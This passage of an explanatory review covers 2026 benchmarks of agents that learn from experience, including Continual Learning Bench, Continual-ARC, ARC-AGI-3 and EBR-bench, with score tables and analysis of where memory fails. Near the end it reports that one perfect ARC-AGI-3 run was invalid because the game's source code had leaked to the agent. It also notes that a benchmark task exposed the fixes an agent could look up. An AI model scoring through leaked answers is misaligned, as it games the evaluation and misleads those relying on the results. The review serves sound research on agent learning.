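| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
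| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% ± 4.7 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% ± 3.4 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% ± 4.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

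Every combination gained on average. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and for the notepad with two of its three models, but not for Mem0, which matched full context on the same model at the same price.

A note-taker has to decide what to keep before knowing what comes next, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also describes. How much this matters depends on the job. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad did about as well as full context on the radio task and slightly better on sales. Most of its deficit came from poker, where the agent won an average of 2.64 big blinds per hand without memory and only 0.96 with its notes (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Asawa suspects that an agent has more trouble revising conclusions it has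 already written down, but calls this an intuition.

### Where experience helped

An average over the six jobs hides large differences between them. The next table gives the results of applying the formula to each job separately, with both figures for full context.

| Job | What the agent finds out | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | A score for each forecast, and another year of sales from one store | 71% | 57% |
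| Radio channels | Which transmitters are active in each new scan | 24% | 38% |
| Database | The result of every query, and whether the answer was right | 25% | 24% |
| Bug fixing | The output of any command or test it runs | 23% | 7% |
| Poker | Chips won or lost, and sometimes the opponent's cards | 3% | −4% |
| Medical studies | Nothing about the accuracy of its estimates | 7% | −2% |

The sales job accounts for almost half of Sonnet's average gain. The agent works for a fictional furniture retailer with stores in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year it sees the past year's sales from one store and has to forecast five years of demand, including for the stores it can't see. The underlying growth rates for each type of product and place stay constant, although the column names change and irrelevant columns appear. By the third of the twelve forecasts, Sonnet was clearly ahead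 of its stateless version.

The feedback in this job was much better than any real retailer gets. As soon as the agent submitted a five-year forecast, it received a score based on all five years. A human forecaster would have to wait for those years to pass, and might change the outcome by acting on the forecast. The agent could save programs and fitted models in a folder that persisted from one year to the next, so its gain could have come from those files rather than from its context. That is still learning without weight updates, but it makes the memory systems harder to compare.

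Even with such good feedback, the agents could overreact to the latest result. One agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and replaced its growth forecast with a flat one of about 230 a year. After scoring 0.936 in the next round, it decided its forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. Each time, the agent reacted to a single round and gave too little weight to several years of earlier data.

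In the radio job, the agent receives 90 scans of a band of frequencies and reports which parts of it transmitters use. The job mostly requires keeping a good record of earlier scans, because many transmitters fall silent for long periods. A stateless agent can report only what is visible in the current scan, so every model had the same stateless score, 0.22 per scan. With full context, GPT-5.4 reached 0.51. With ACE it stayed at 0.22, which suggests that ACE did not save a usable list of transmitters.

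This environment makes learning easy, because any transmitter the agent has seen remains part of the correct answer. It is also a narrow test of expertise, because the correct answer is the same 13 channels at every scan. The agent is answering one question 90 times with better and better evidence. Eight of those channels are almost entirely silent during the first 30 scans, so no agent could score perfectly in that period.

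The poker results are harder to explain. The cues are highly valid, because each opponent follows a fixed rule with no randomness. One calls every bet, one folds unless its cards are strong, and one bets aggressively. The profit on a single hand depends heavily on luck, but an agent can recognize an opponent that never folds whatever the cards are. Yet Sonnet with full context won only 2.83 big blinds per hand, compared with 2.64 stateless and 9.49 for the simulated expert. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its history than without it. The opponent changes four times in 120 hands, which may hurt an agent that keeps playing as if it faced the previous one. But the environment still provides the information, so the agents are probably mostly at fault.

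This is less certain for the medical studies. The agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease. It sees 20 datasets from five studies, each with its own variable names and biased sample. For example, a hospital registry contains too many patients with metabolic illness, and a community screening programme contains too many healthy volunteers. An agent that takes each study at face value will learn false correlations. To correct them, it has to combine the studies, and it gets no feedback on how accurate its estimates were. Hogarth would call this a wicked environment. It also fits poorly with the benchmark's requirement that early problems supply useful feedback, although the specialists judged the job learnable.

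On the fifteenth dataset, one agent found that the definitions of 28 of the 36 groups used variables missing from the current study. It had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the definitions belonged to some other study. It gave all 28 groups the same overall survival figures and scored 0.005, out of a maximum of about 0.16.

The gains and losses on this job also deserve little trust. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, and their intervals treat it as exact. Five of the twelve systems used GPT-5.4, and without memory their total scores on the medical studies ranged from 0.38 to 1.38. That spread is wider than any gain or loss that memory produced. The system with the lowest baseline had the largest gain of the five, and the one with the highest baseline had the largest loss, which is what luck in a single run would look like. (The systems'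 instructions also differ, so luck may not be the whole explanation.)

### Stability and plasticity

An agent in a changing environment needs both *stability*, the ability to retain knowledge that still applies, and *plasticity*, the ability to learn what is new. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain between the two using the points where a job changes, such as the migration or the arrival of a new poker opponent. On the first problem after a change, the agent has only its older experience, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gains on all the other problems as plasticity.

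Each part is the average gain on its own problems, multiplied by those problems' share of the sequence and divided by the headroom, so the two parts add up to the normalised gain. Suppose an agent's stateless version scores 0.2 on each of the 40 database questions. The agent also scores 0.2 on question 1, but it scores 0 on question 21, the first after the migration, and 0.5 on the other 38. Those 38 questions contribute 38/40 × 0.3/0.8, or 35.6 percentage points, to plasticity. Questions 1 and 21 have an average gain of −0.1, so they contribute 2/40 × −0.1/0.8, or −0.6 points, to stability.

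On this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable combination, although it adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so any gains came from adapting to the current stage of a job.

The split is coarser than you would expect from the names. Each run has only one first answer after the migration, and as the example shows, even a disastrous one barely affects the total. Plasticity also includes some retention. When the poker opponent who calls every bet returns after 30 hands, an agent that recognises him on the second hand gets credit for plasticity, even though an old memory helped it.

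### Later models and better-sorted experience

In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues publish with the company Snorkel AI still listed only the original twelve systems. It didn't include models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which appear on Snorkel's leaderboards for other benchmarks. Its averages differ a little from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Claude Code ties with full context on Sonnet 4.6, at 24.1%, and Mem0 leads full context on GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%.

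*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. The team, at Meta, shuffled the six jobs together with 97 simulated banking conversations, so an agent might go from a poker hand to a database question to a customer. They didn't tell the agent which job each problem belonged to. They compared four arrangements: no memory, one shared history, separate histories, and separate histories with a choice of memory systems. In the last two, the model read each new problem along with short descriptions of its existing histories, then picked one or started another.

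| Model | No memory | One history | Separate histories | Separate, with choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5% | −3.0% | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0% | 16.8% | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 40.1% |

These are normalised rewards, averaged over seven jobs. One shared history was the best method when each job ran separately, but now its average gain was only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 22.2 for separate histories and 28.0 with a choice of memory. Limited space may be part of the reason. Each history could hold 100,000 tokens, so an agent with several could keep far more than an agent with one. But lack of space wouldn't explain why Opus 5 did slightly worse with the shared history than with no memory at all.

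GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were good at the sorting itself. When the researchers assigned every problem to the right collection by hand, the two models' scores rose by only about one percentage point. They also scored well above the GPT-5.4 reference without any memory, which suggests that general ability matters more on this benchmark than its designers intended. (The banking conversations use a different scale and account for some of the difference.)

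Being able to choose a type of memory helped most on jobs that required statistics. Besides transcripts and written strategies, the model could choose among three programs: one for repeated numerical outcomes, one for survival curves, and one for noisy measurements of lasting objects. With these available, all four models did better on the medical studies than with transcripts alone. So an agent with a suitable statistical tool can learn at least some of the structure that earlier agents missed. However, the researchers chose these programs while developing their system on the same benchmark, and the three closely match its sales, medical and radio jobs. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace would have to work out which kind of statistical model it needed.

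Philip and colleagues also found flaws in two of the released jobs. In the bug-fixing job, the agent's copy of each project included the official tests and the project's later history, which contained the fixes, so an agent could have looked up the answer. In the sales job, they objected to the persistent folder because it let agents carry over knowledge outside the memory system under test. They fixed both problems, so their scores on these jobs aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

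Full context has also lost its lead on the separate jobs. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, tested a more careful kind of note-taking called RIKA on four models. Its average normalised score was higher than that of full context on every one: 23.2% against 18.3% on GPT-5.4, 14.1% against 7.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 16.3% against 4.3% on MiniMax-M3, and 13.0% against 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. (For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the full-context scores equal the original ones on five of the six jobs, so they are probably the same runs.)

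RIKA breaks an agent's lessons into single claims. A claim the agent has directly observed, such as where a table stores order amounts, goes into the notes at once. A general rule the agent has inferred, such as that pending orders don't count as revenue, goes in only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by at least three. RIKA can also remove a claim when new evidence contradicts it.

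Huang and Ma had good reason to be strict. They removed one claim at a time from the notes that four existing memory systems had made on three of the jobs, and measured how DeepSeek-V4-Flash did on later problems with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the claims made the agent perform worse. Mem0 had the smallest share, at 12% to 13%, and ACE had 19% to 23%. On the database job, the harmful claims were ones the agent still held ten questions after the migration. RIKA's database score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 when it admitted every claim immediately, but only to 0.27 when it made every claim wait.

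Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. On the radio job, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.52 with full context and only 0.23 with RIKA. No method solved the medical studies, where 22 of the 24 combinations of model and memory that Huang and Ma tried did worse than simply answering with the current study's average for every group of patients.

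## Puzzles that return after a delay

An agent that doesn't improve with experience may have learned nothing, or it may have learned something and failed to use it later. The scores in Continual Learning Bench rarely show which happened. For *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a simpler environment and read the files that agents saved there to see what the agents kept and whether they retrieved it when needed.

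The environment consists of puzzles from ARC, a collection that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines out from every coloured cell. An agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times. A puzzle usually appears a few times, gives way to others, and then returns. Half the gaps last five visits or fewer, but the longest lasts 141.

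Each time a puzzle returns, it has a new input grid, so the agent can reuse the rule but not its earlier answer. Each puzzle keeps the same label throughout, so the agent doesn't have to recognise it from the grid.

### What a visit costs

The agent starts each visit with the label and the input grid, but no examples. It can request up to eight demonstrations, each a new pair of input and output grids, and each uses 1 point of a 16-point budget. A wrong answer also uses 1 point, and the agent learns only that the answer was wrong. A correct answer ends the visit. After eight wrong answers, the visit ends unsolved and counts as using all 16 points, however few demonstrations the agent requested. An agent that remembers the rule uses no points, while one that requests three demonstrations and succeeds on its second answer uses 4 points, or 25% of the budget.

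Lenton and colleagues compared each agent with its stateless baseline. No memory can help with the first visit to a puzzle, so they also calculated how many points an agent with perfect memory would use if it matched the baseline on first visits and used none on returns. The *learnable budget* is the difference between the points used by the baseline and by the agent with perfect memory. If the baseline uses 25% of its points, perfect memory would use 5% and the agent uses 15%, the agent has saved 10 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 0.5 of the learnable budget.

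After the 200 visits, the researchers froze the agent's memory and gave it two tests. One had four new inputs for each of the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other had 100 puzzles the agent had never seen. On these tests, the saving is measured as a fraction of the baseline's total spending.

They also built two simple memory systems for comparison. A demonstration cache keeps every demonstration the model has bought and shows it again for free. With a program library, the model writes each rule as a Python program. The library keeps the program if it reproduces all the demonstrations, and runs it first when the puzzle returns.

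### Three harnesses with and without instructions

The study mainly tested prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, three general-purpose harnesses with their own memory. (Lenton's employer also builds agent systems, but none of these.) All three ran on GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each visit began a new conversation, so the agents could carry information over only in saved files and could not replay the full history, which did so well on Continual Learning Bench. When the researchers tried one long conversation instead, the agents benefited from the transcript but lost the benefit whenever the harness condensed it, and two of the harnesses got worse as the transcript grew.

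The agents were told that puzzles would return with new inputs and that every demonstration and wrong answer would count against them. Even so, the harnesses on their own produced no measurable savings. They saved between −0.15 and 0.04 of the learnable budget, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for the demonstration cache.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, they sent the agent a message after every visit, asking it to store anything that might be useful next time. In the other, they gave it a full procedure: write the rule as a program, check it against the demonstrations, store it under the puzzle's label, and look for it first when the puzzle returns. With this procedure, the harnesses saved between 0.17 and 0.62 of the learnable budget, depending on the harness and the effort level. The program library saved between 0.49 and 0.62.

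The table gives the savings on new inputs for familiar puzzles, at high effort.

| Harness | Left to itself | Asked to save | Told to keep a program per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| hermes-agent | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| openclaw | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The cache saved 0.51 on this test and the library saved 0.73. The 0.18 and 0.07 in the middle column could be chance. The last column compares each harness with a baseline that followed the same procedure but then lost its files, so the savings come from the files the agent kept, not from better working habits.

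The failures in the first column come from the agent, meaning the model and its harness together, and not from the environment. Each rule holds every time and every answer gets an accurate verdict, so the environment meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The program library also shows that the same model can learn from this feedback.

### Five points at which learning can fail

An agent has to do five things before a returning puzzle becomes cheaper:

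1. find the rule;
2. choose to save it;
3. save it in a usable form;
4. retrieve it when the puzzle returns;
5. apply it to the new input.

**Finding the rule** was seldom difficult for the stronger models. Once every puzzle had appeared, GPT-6 Luna at high effort solved the puzzle on 93% to 95% of visits in these harnesses, even with its memory erased. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion weights, had serious difficulty. In every version of prime-agent that relied on notes, between 48% and 68% of its visits ended early, nearly always because its replies contained no action that the software could read. Qwen solved so few puzzles that it had few rules to save.

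With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent failed at **choosing to save** its notes, which disappear at the end of a session unless the agent marks them as global. The prompt explained this, but over 600 sessions the model never marked one. When the researchers asked it to save, it solved 47% of returning puzzles at no cost at high effort. Without that request, it had done so on at most one return in 175. A flaw in the set-up complicates this result, because some of prime-agent's add-ons, including one for reviewing its own memory, failed to load. The researchers reran two other models with the add-ons working and found no improvement beyond chance, but they didn't rerun GPT-6 Luna.

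**The form of the memory** was the problem in hermes-agent. The agent loaded a skill file on 175, 175 and 174 of the 175 returns at the three effort levels, but the files mostly held general advice about solving puzzles, which doesn't save it from buying a demonstration. The advice may even have got in the way. At low effort, the agent ran code 2.7 times per visit, compared with 15.4 times for the baseline.

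On 46 returns at low effort, hermes-agent retrieved something that named the right puzzle. It solved 52% of these, compared with 81% of the others. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent that runs on hermes-agent, emphasizes this difference. However, the agent may have written files mainly about puzzles it found hard, in which case the lower success rate doesn't mean that the files did harm.

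Programs have the advantage that an agent can test them before trusting them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that kept prose notes on unfamiliar games. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as fact from then on. If it had written the rule as a script, it could have run the script against the recorded game to check for mismatches.

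**Retrieving the rule** failed most visibly when prime-agent ran on another open model, GLM-5.3 Flash. Unlike GPT-6 Luna, GLM saved many notes, 106 in all, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. But the harness displayed at most six notes at the start of a visit, and it selected them without information about which puzzle was next. GLM returned 154 times to a puzzle whose rule it had saved, and the harness displayed that rule on only 40 of those returns. GLM solved the puzzle on all 40 and used 10.6% of the budget, compared with 23.7% on the other 114, which is about as much as the baseline used on its returns. GLM could have searched its notes for the missing rule, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 returns. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, uses this case to warn companies that having the right information in memory isn't enough.

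Openclaw had a similar problem. When asked to save notes, it wrote 84 at high effort, 50 of them named after individual puzzles. But it opened the right note on only 1 of the 131 logged returns, because nothing at the start of a conversation pointed to the notes. Under the full procedure, which names the folder to look in, agents in all three harnesses opened the puzzle's program before their first action on 75% to 100% of returns.

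**Applying the rule** is hard to observe separately, but one experiment comes close. GLM played all 200 visits and saved a checked program for each puzzle. Qwen then played with GLM's files and the full procedure. In the last 50 visits, Qwen opened the puzzle's program 30 times. The program would have produced the right grid in 27 of these, but Qwen solved only 17. In two cases, it had miscopied the input grid into the program.

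Qwen lost at least as much by failing to look things up. It saved 0.34 on new inputs for familiar puzzles when GLM's files were in a folder, and 0.64 when all 71 files were pasted into its prompt.

The researchers reran GLM, varying the average gap between visits to the same puzzle from 1 visit to about 21, and longer gaps did not visibly reduce its savings. A file doesn't degrade over time, although in a busier workplace it might become harder to find as other files accumulate.

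People who already knew how the puzzles worked wrote the successful procedure. It suits the puzzles unusually well because a few demonstrations can expose a faulty program. An agent at a company can test a database query in much the same way, but it can't do this for a lesson about which customers are likely to complain. The experiment therefore shows that current agents can keep and reuse a rule when someone tells them what to keep, but it gives little reason to think they would work out such a procedure themselves.

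Stronger models might save some of the learnable budget without the procedure, but Kimi K3.1 Pro showed no clear sign of doing so. On the harder puzzles of ARC's second edition, it saved 0.04 of the learnable budget by itself in prime-agent, which could be chance, and 0.66 with the procedure. Lenton and colleagues didn't run the most capable models through the full sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of a sample of the easier puzzles from three demonstrations and a single answer, so a fair test of such models would need harder puzzles.

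### Puzzles the agent had never met

The saved programs were as specific as the knowledge that a company stores prices in cents, which helps with any question about those prices but not with an unrelated table. None of the agents that followed the procedure saved a reliable amount on the 100 unfamiliar puzzles. Among the harnesses, only GLM with its own prose notes did, saving about 0.08 over three runs of the sequence and many repeats of the test.

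In principle, more could carry over, because the rules of the familiar puzzles share many basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells. The researchers told GLM to collect reusable functions for these operations. It collected 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called one function that contained the whole solution to one puzzle. The researchers then gave it 131 functions that did perform basic operations. GLM used them on fewer than one visit in ten, with no measurable savings.

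These results don't rule out that general notes can be useful. *ArcMemo* (2025) stored abstract concepts drawn from solved ARC puzzles, and its model scored higher with this memory than without it. Continual-ARC is a demanding test of such notes because even an agent that has them must spend points on at least one demonstration to learn what an unfamiliar puzzle requires. With the full procedure but no memory, GLM spent an average of 2.60 points per unfamiliar puzzle, 1.86 of them on demonstrations.

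### Training the 9-billion-parameter model

Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen's weights during the sequence, using a 2011 method called DAgger. Whenever Qwen had to act, they prompted GLM for the action it would have taken in the same situation. Between visits, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. After this training, Qwen saved 0.57 on new inputs for familiar puzzles and 0.29 on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with no measurable savings on either when it used notes it had written itself.

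Some of that gain came from learning to use the prime-agent harness. Before training, Qwen solved about 19 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness, but 31 when it exchanged plain messages with no tools. After training, it solved 49 in the harness. So about 12 of the 30 extra puzzles only brought it up to the score it already had without the harness.

The researchers conclude from the other 18 that Qwen also learned something about ARC itself, which is plausible but not established by the comparison. The harness lets a model run code, which helps any model that can use it well. GLM, for example, solved about 94% of the unfamiliar puzzles with the harness and 78% without it. Some of Qwen's remaining improvement may therefore be skill with the tools. Testing the trained model without the harness would be more direct.

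Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Qwen failed to produce a readable action on about two thirds of its test visits before training, and on 42% of the unfamiliar puzzles after it. Among the visits it completed, its success rate rose from roughly 58% to 84%. A page of advice also produced only part of the effect. GLM had read this page of general rules when it supplied its replies, and giving the same page to the untrained Qwen saved 0.09 on unfamiliar puzzles.

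On familiar puzzles, text did as well as training. Qwen saved 0.64 with all of GLM's files in its prompt, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.57 it saved after training. On unfamiliar puzzles, it saved only 0.02 with the same files. Training used far more teaching from GLM, however. The files came to about 89,000 tokens, while GLM's replies for training came to 21.3 million, 162 times what Qwen could read at once. Training took 263 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors and cost about $1,250, including GLM's replies. It also needed a stronger model that could already solve the puzzles. When the researchers had Qwen learn only from whether it won, it stalled after a few early successes.

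## Unfamiliar games, played once and played repeatedly

Agents in Continual-ARC know what kind of puzzle they face and can buy demonstrations of its rule. In two other benchmarks, agents have to learn a game by playing it. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into a small video game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. EBR-bench gives an agent the rulebook of a complicated board game and several plays in which to improve. In July 2026, leading models were no better at the board game after 30 plays than at the start. Two months later, a newer model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

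### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The game changes only when the agent acts, so any change on the screen results from its last action.

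Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine the rules the player has met so far. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers ran programs that acted at random for up to a million steps to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player through any level after the tutorial.

The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. Only moves that affect the game count, so between moves an agent can reason, write code and run simulations at any length without lowering its score. *Schema* (2026) explains that the reference for each level is the number of actions people needed when they first played the game, and that the penalty for exceeding it is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026)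 describes the weights as triangular, with 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a six-level game, an agent that completes only the first level, the tutorial, therefore earns about 5%.

The foundation has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for its own tests of models, and 55 private games for a competition. Anyone can play the public games and keep adjusting an agent until it wins, so a high score on those games is much weaker evidence that the agent learned the rules by itself.

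### Scores since March

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. The low scores were partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a July test of GPT-5.6 with a different harness. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

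ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, compares two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's score and the approximate cost of the whole test at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost with notes | Cost with reasoning preserved |
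|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At high effort, the same model scored 45 points more when it kept its reasoning than when it relied on notes. This agrees with Continual Learning Bench, where keeping the full history usually beat taking notes. Effort made a large difference only with notes, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game from what it wrote down. More effort also made the test cheaper, since Astra then finished the games in fewer actions. (Neither harness is a stateless baseline, so these scores don't show how much Astra gained from remembering anything at all.)

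Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter.

NVIDIA's score of 100% came earlier, on the 25 public games. In August, NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a general-purpose coding agent system it had already used to speed up GPU code. AVO has persistent memory and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. The agent completed all 183 public levels, and NVIDIA reports that the model scored 30% without AVO.

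The independent researcher Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, got the same perfect score with the same model. Wu's agent writes its theory of a game as a program, then checks that the program reproduces the moves so far and predicts new ones. But one perfect run was invalid because the game's source code had leaked to the agent. In a control condition without Wu's harness, the agents rebuilt it. This weakens the comparison, but it also suggests that a strong model may sometimes find a good way of working without instructions, though the agents in Continual-ARC did not. Wu concludes that scores on the public games are no longer a good measure of which agent is better.

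### An open model and its files

The ARC-AGI-3 competition runs on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Agents play hidden games without internet access, on limited hardware and for at most nine hours, so entrants have to use open models. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. In November, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* scored 16.53 on the hidden games.

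*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes an agent that had scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is based on private games. The agent runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics processor.

The agent learns a game by testing one idea at a time. For example, it might suspect that a certain key rotates a block and try a short batch of actions to find out. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it can reuse. These files remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one begins.

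Agents rarely keep a list of rejected hypotheses, but one is useful here because every repeated test uses up actions. Separating confirmed rules from guesses also matters, since the ARC-AGI-3 agent went wrong by treating a guess about a move limit as fact. Frieder's agent has to test a guess before recording it as confirmed, though a poor test could still lead it to the same mistake.

Frieder did not train the weights on the test games, and the agent stores what it learns during a game only in its context and files. However, one of the submissions selected for the competition used weights from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Frieder's system records the agent's play for use in such training. On ARC-AGI-3, the new weights replaced the original ones six hours into the nine-hour run. They could make the agent better at games of this type, but they contained no information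 about the particular test games. Frieder attributes the high scores to many choices about design, training and computing, so the files explain only part of the scores.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs eventually won the competition with 72.56%, so open models on very limited hardware scored far higher than the best commercial models had in March. Kaggle decides its competitions on a separate private leaderboard, so the 72.56% isn't directly comparable with Frieder's figure.

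### The same board game, again and again

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, overcoming obstacles and pursuing objectives. The game is obscure, so models probably learned little about it in training, whereas walkthroughs of a famous game such as Pokémon Red are widely available online. Earthborne Rangers also consists almost entirely of cards, so models that are bad at reading images are at less of a disadvantage.

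In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, each play covers the first five days of the game's story and has 21 objectives, which the agent has to discover. An experienced person needs two to four hours per play. The agent has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards. It normally plays ten times in a row, and its score is the better of the last two plays. It knows that only those two count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The harness condenses the conversation several times in every play, so the agent can reliably keep specific information only in its notes.

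Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player could reach. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from the year before, but only because their scores started higher.

Later in July, Epoch AI added something close to a stateless baseline. It gave agents only two plays and told them to score as high as possible immediately, then subtracted their score from the score agents achieved after eight practice plays. This *learning score* was at first negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI had found that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or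 three more.

The July finding is now out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays, and that they improve almost as much as people do.

The human figures come from 15 recruits, two of whom dropped out. They played through a text interface much like the agents', for up to 60 hours, and the best of them completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI couldn't get a stateless baseline for people, who remember earlier plays, so it compared their last two plays with their first two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early plays wouldn't count, but the transcripts showed them making an earnest effort from the beginning.

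An agent can get a high score without getting a high learning score. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra completed every objective on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the game's strategy, and the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI had banned it in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick. Finding and remembering such a card is real but very narrow expertise in this game, and the ban made it unusable.

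### Why practice helped so little at first

Some of the contrast between the two benchmarks comes from comparing different models. The models that failed to improve in July were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the leading models had also done very badly on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The games also differ in several ways that could make one benchmark's games harder to learn than the other's.

A single move reveals much more in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent presses a key and sees what happens, than in Earthborne Rangers. The most important decision in Earthborne Rangers comes before play begins, when the player builds a deck of 24 cards. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, but the agent finds out how well it did only five game days later, after many other choices that also affected the result.

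That delay doesn't explain the July agents' main weakness, which was handling fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes less fatigue gets more rounds. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, or 7.7 rounds a day, because they often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles around them. Agents see fatigue in the round it happens, so if late feedback had been the main obstacle, fatigue should have fallen with practice even while scores stayed flat. Epoch AI saw no such improvement.

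Chance is another difference. *Memento 3* (2026) treats each ARC-AGI-3 level as deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. One contradicting observation is then enough to discard a theory, although a later level can still introduce a new mechanic. In a game with shuffled cards, as in poker, a single score is weak evidence about a plan. But people improved anyway, and so have the newest models. Fatigue also averages out quickly. At 7.7 rounds a day, an agent plays about 38 rounds in five days and more than 1,000 in 30 plays, which should be enough to show that its tactics are poor.

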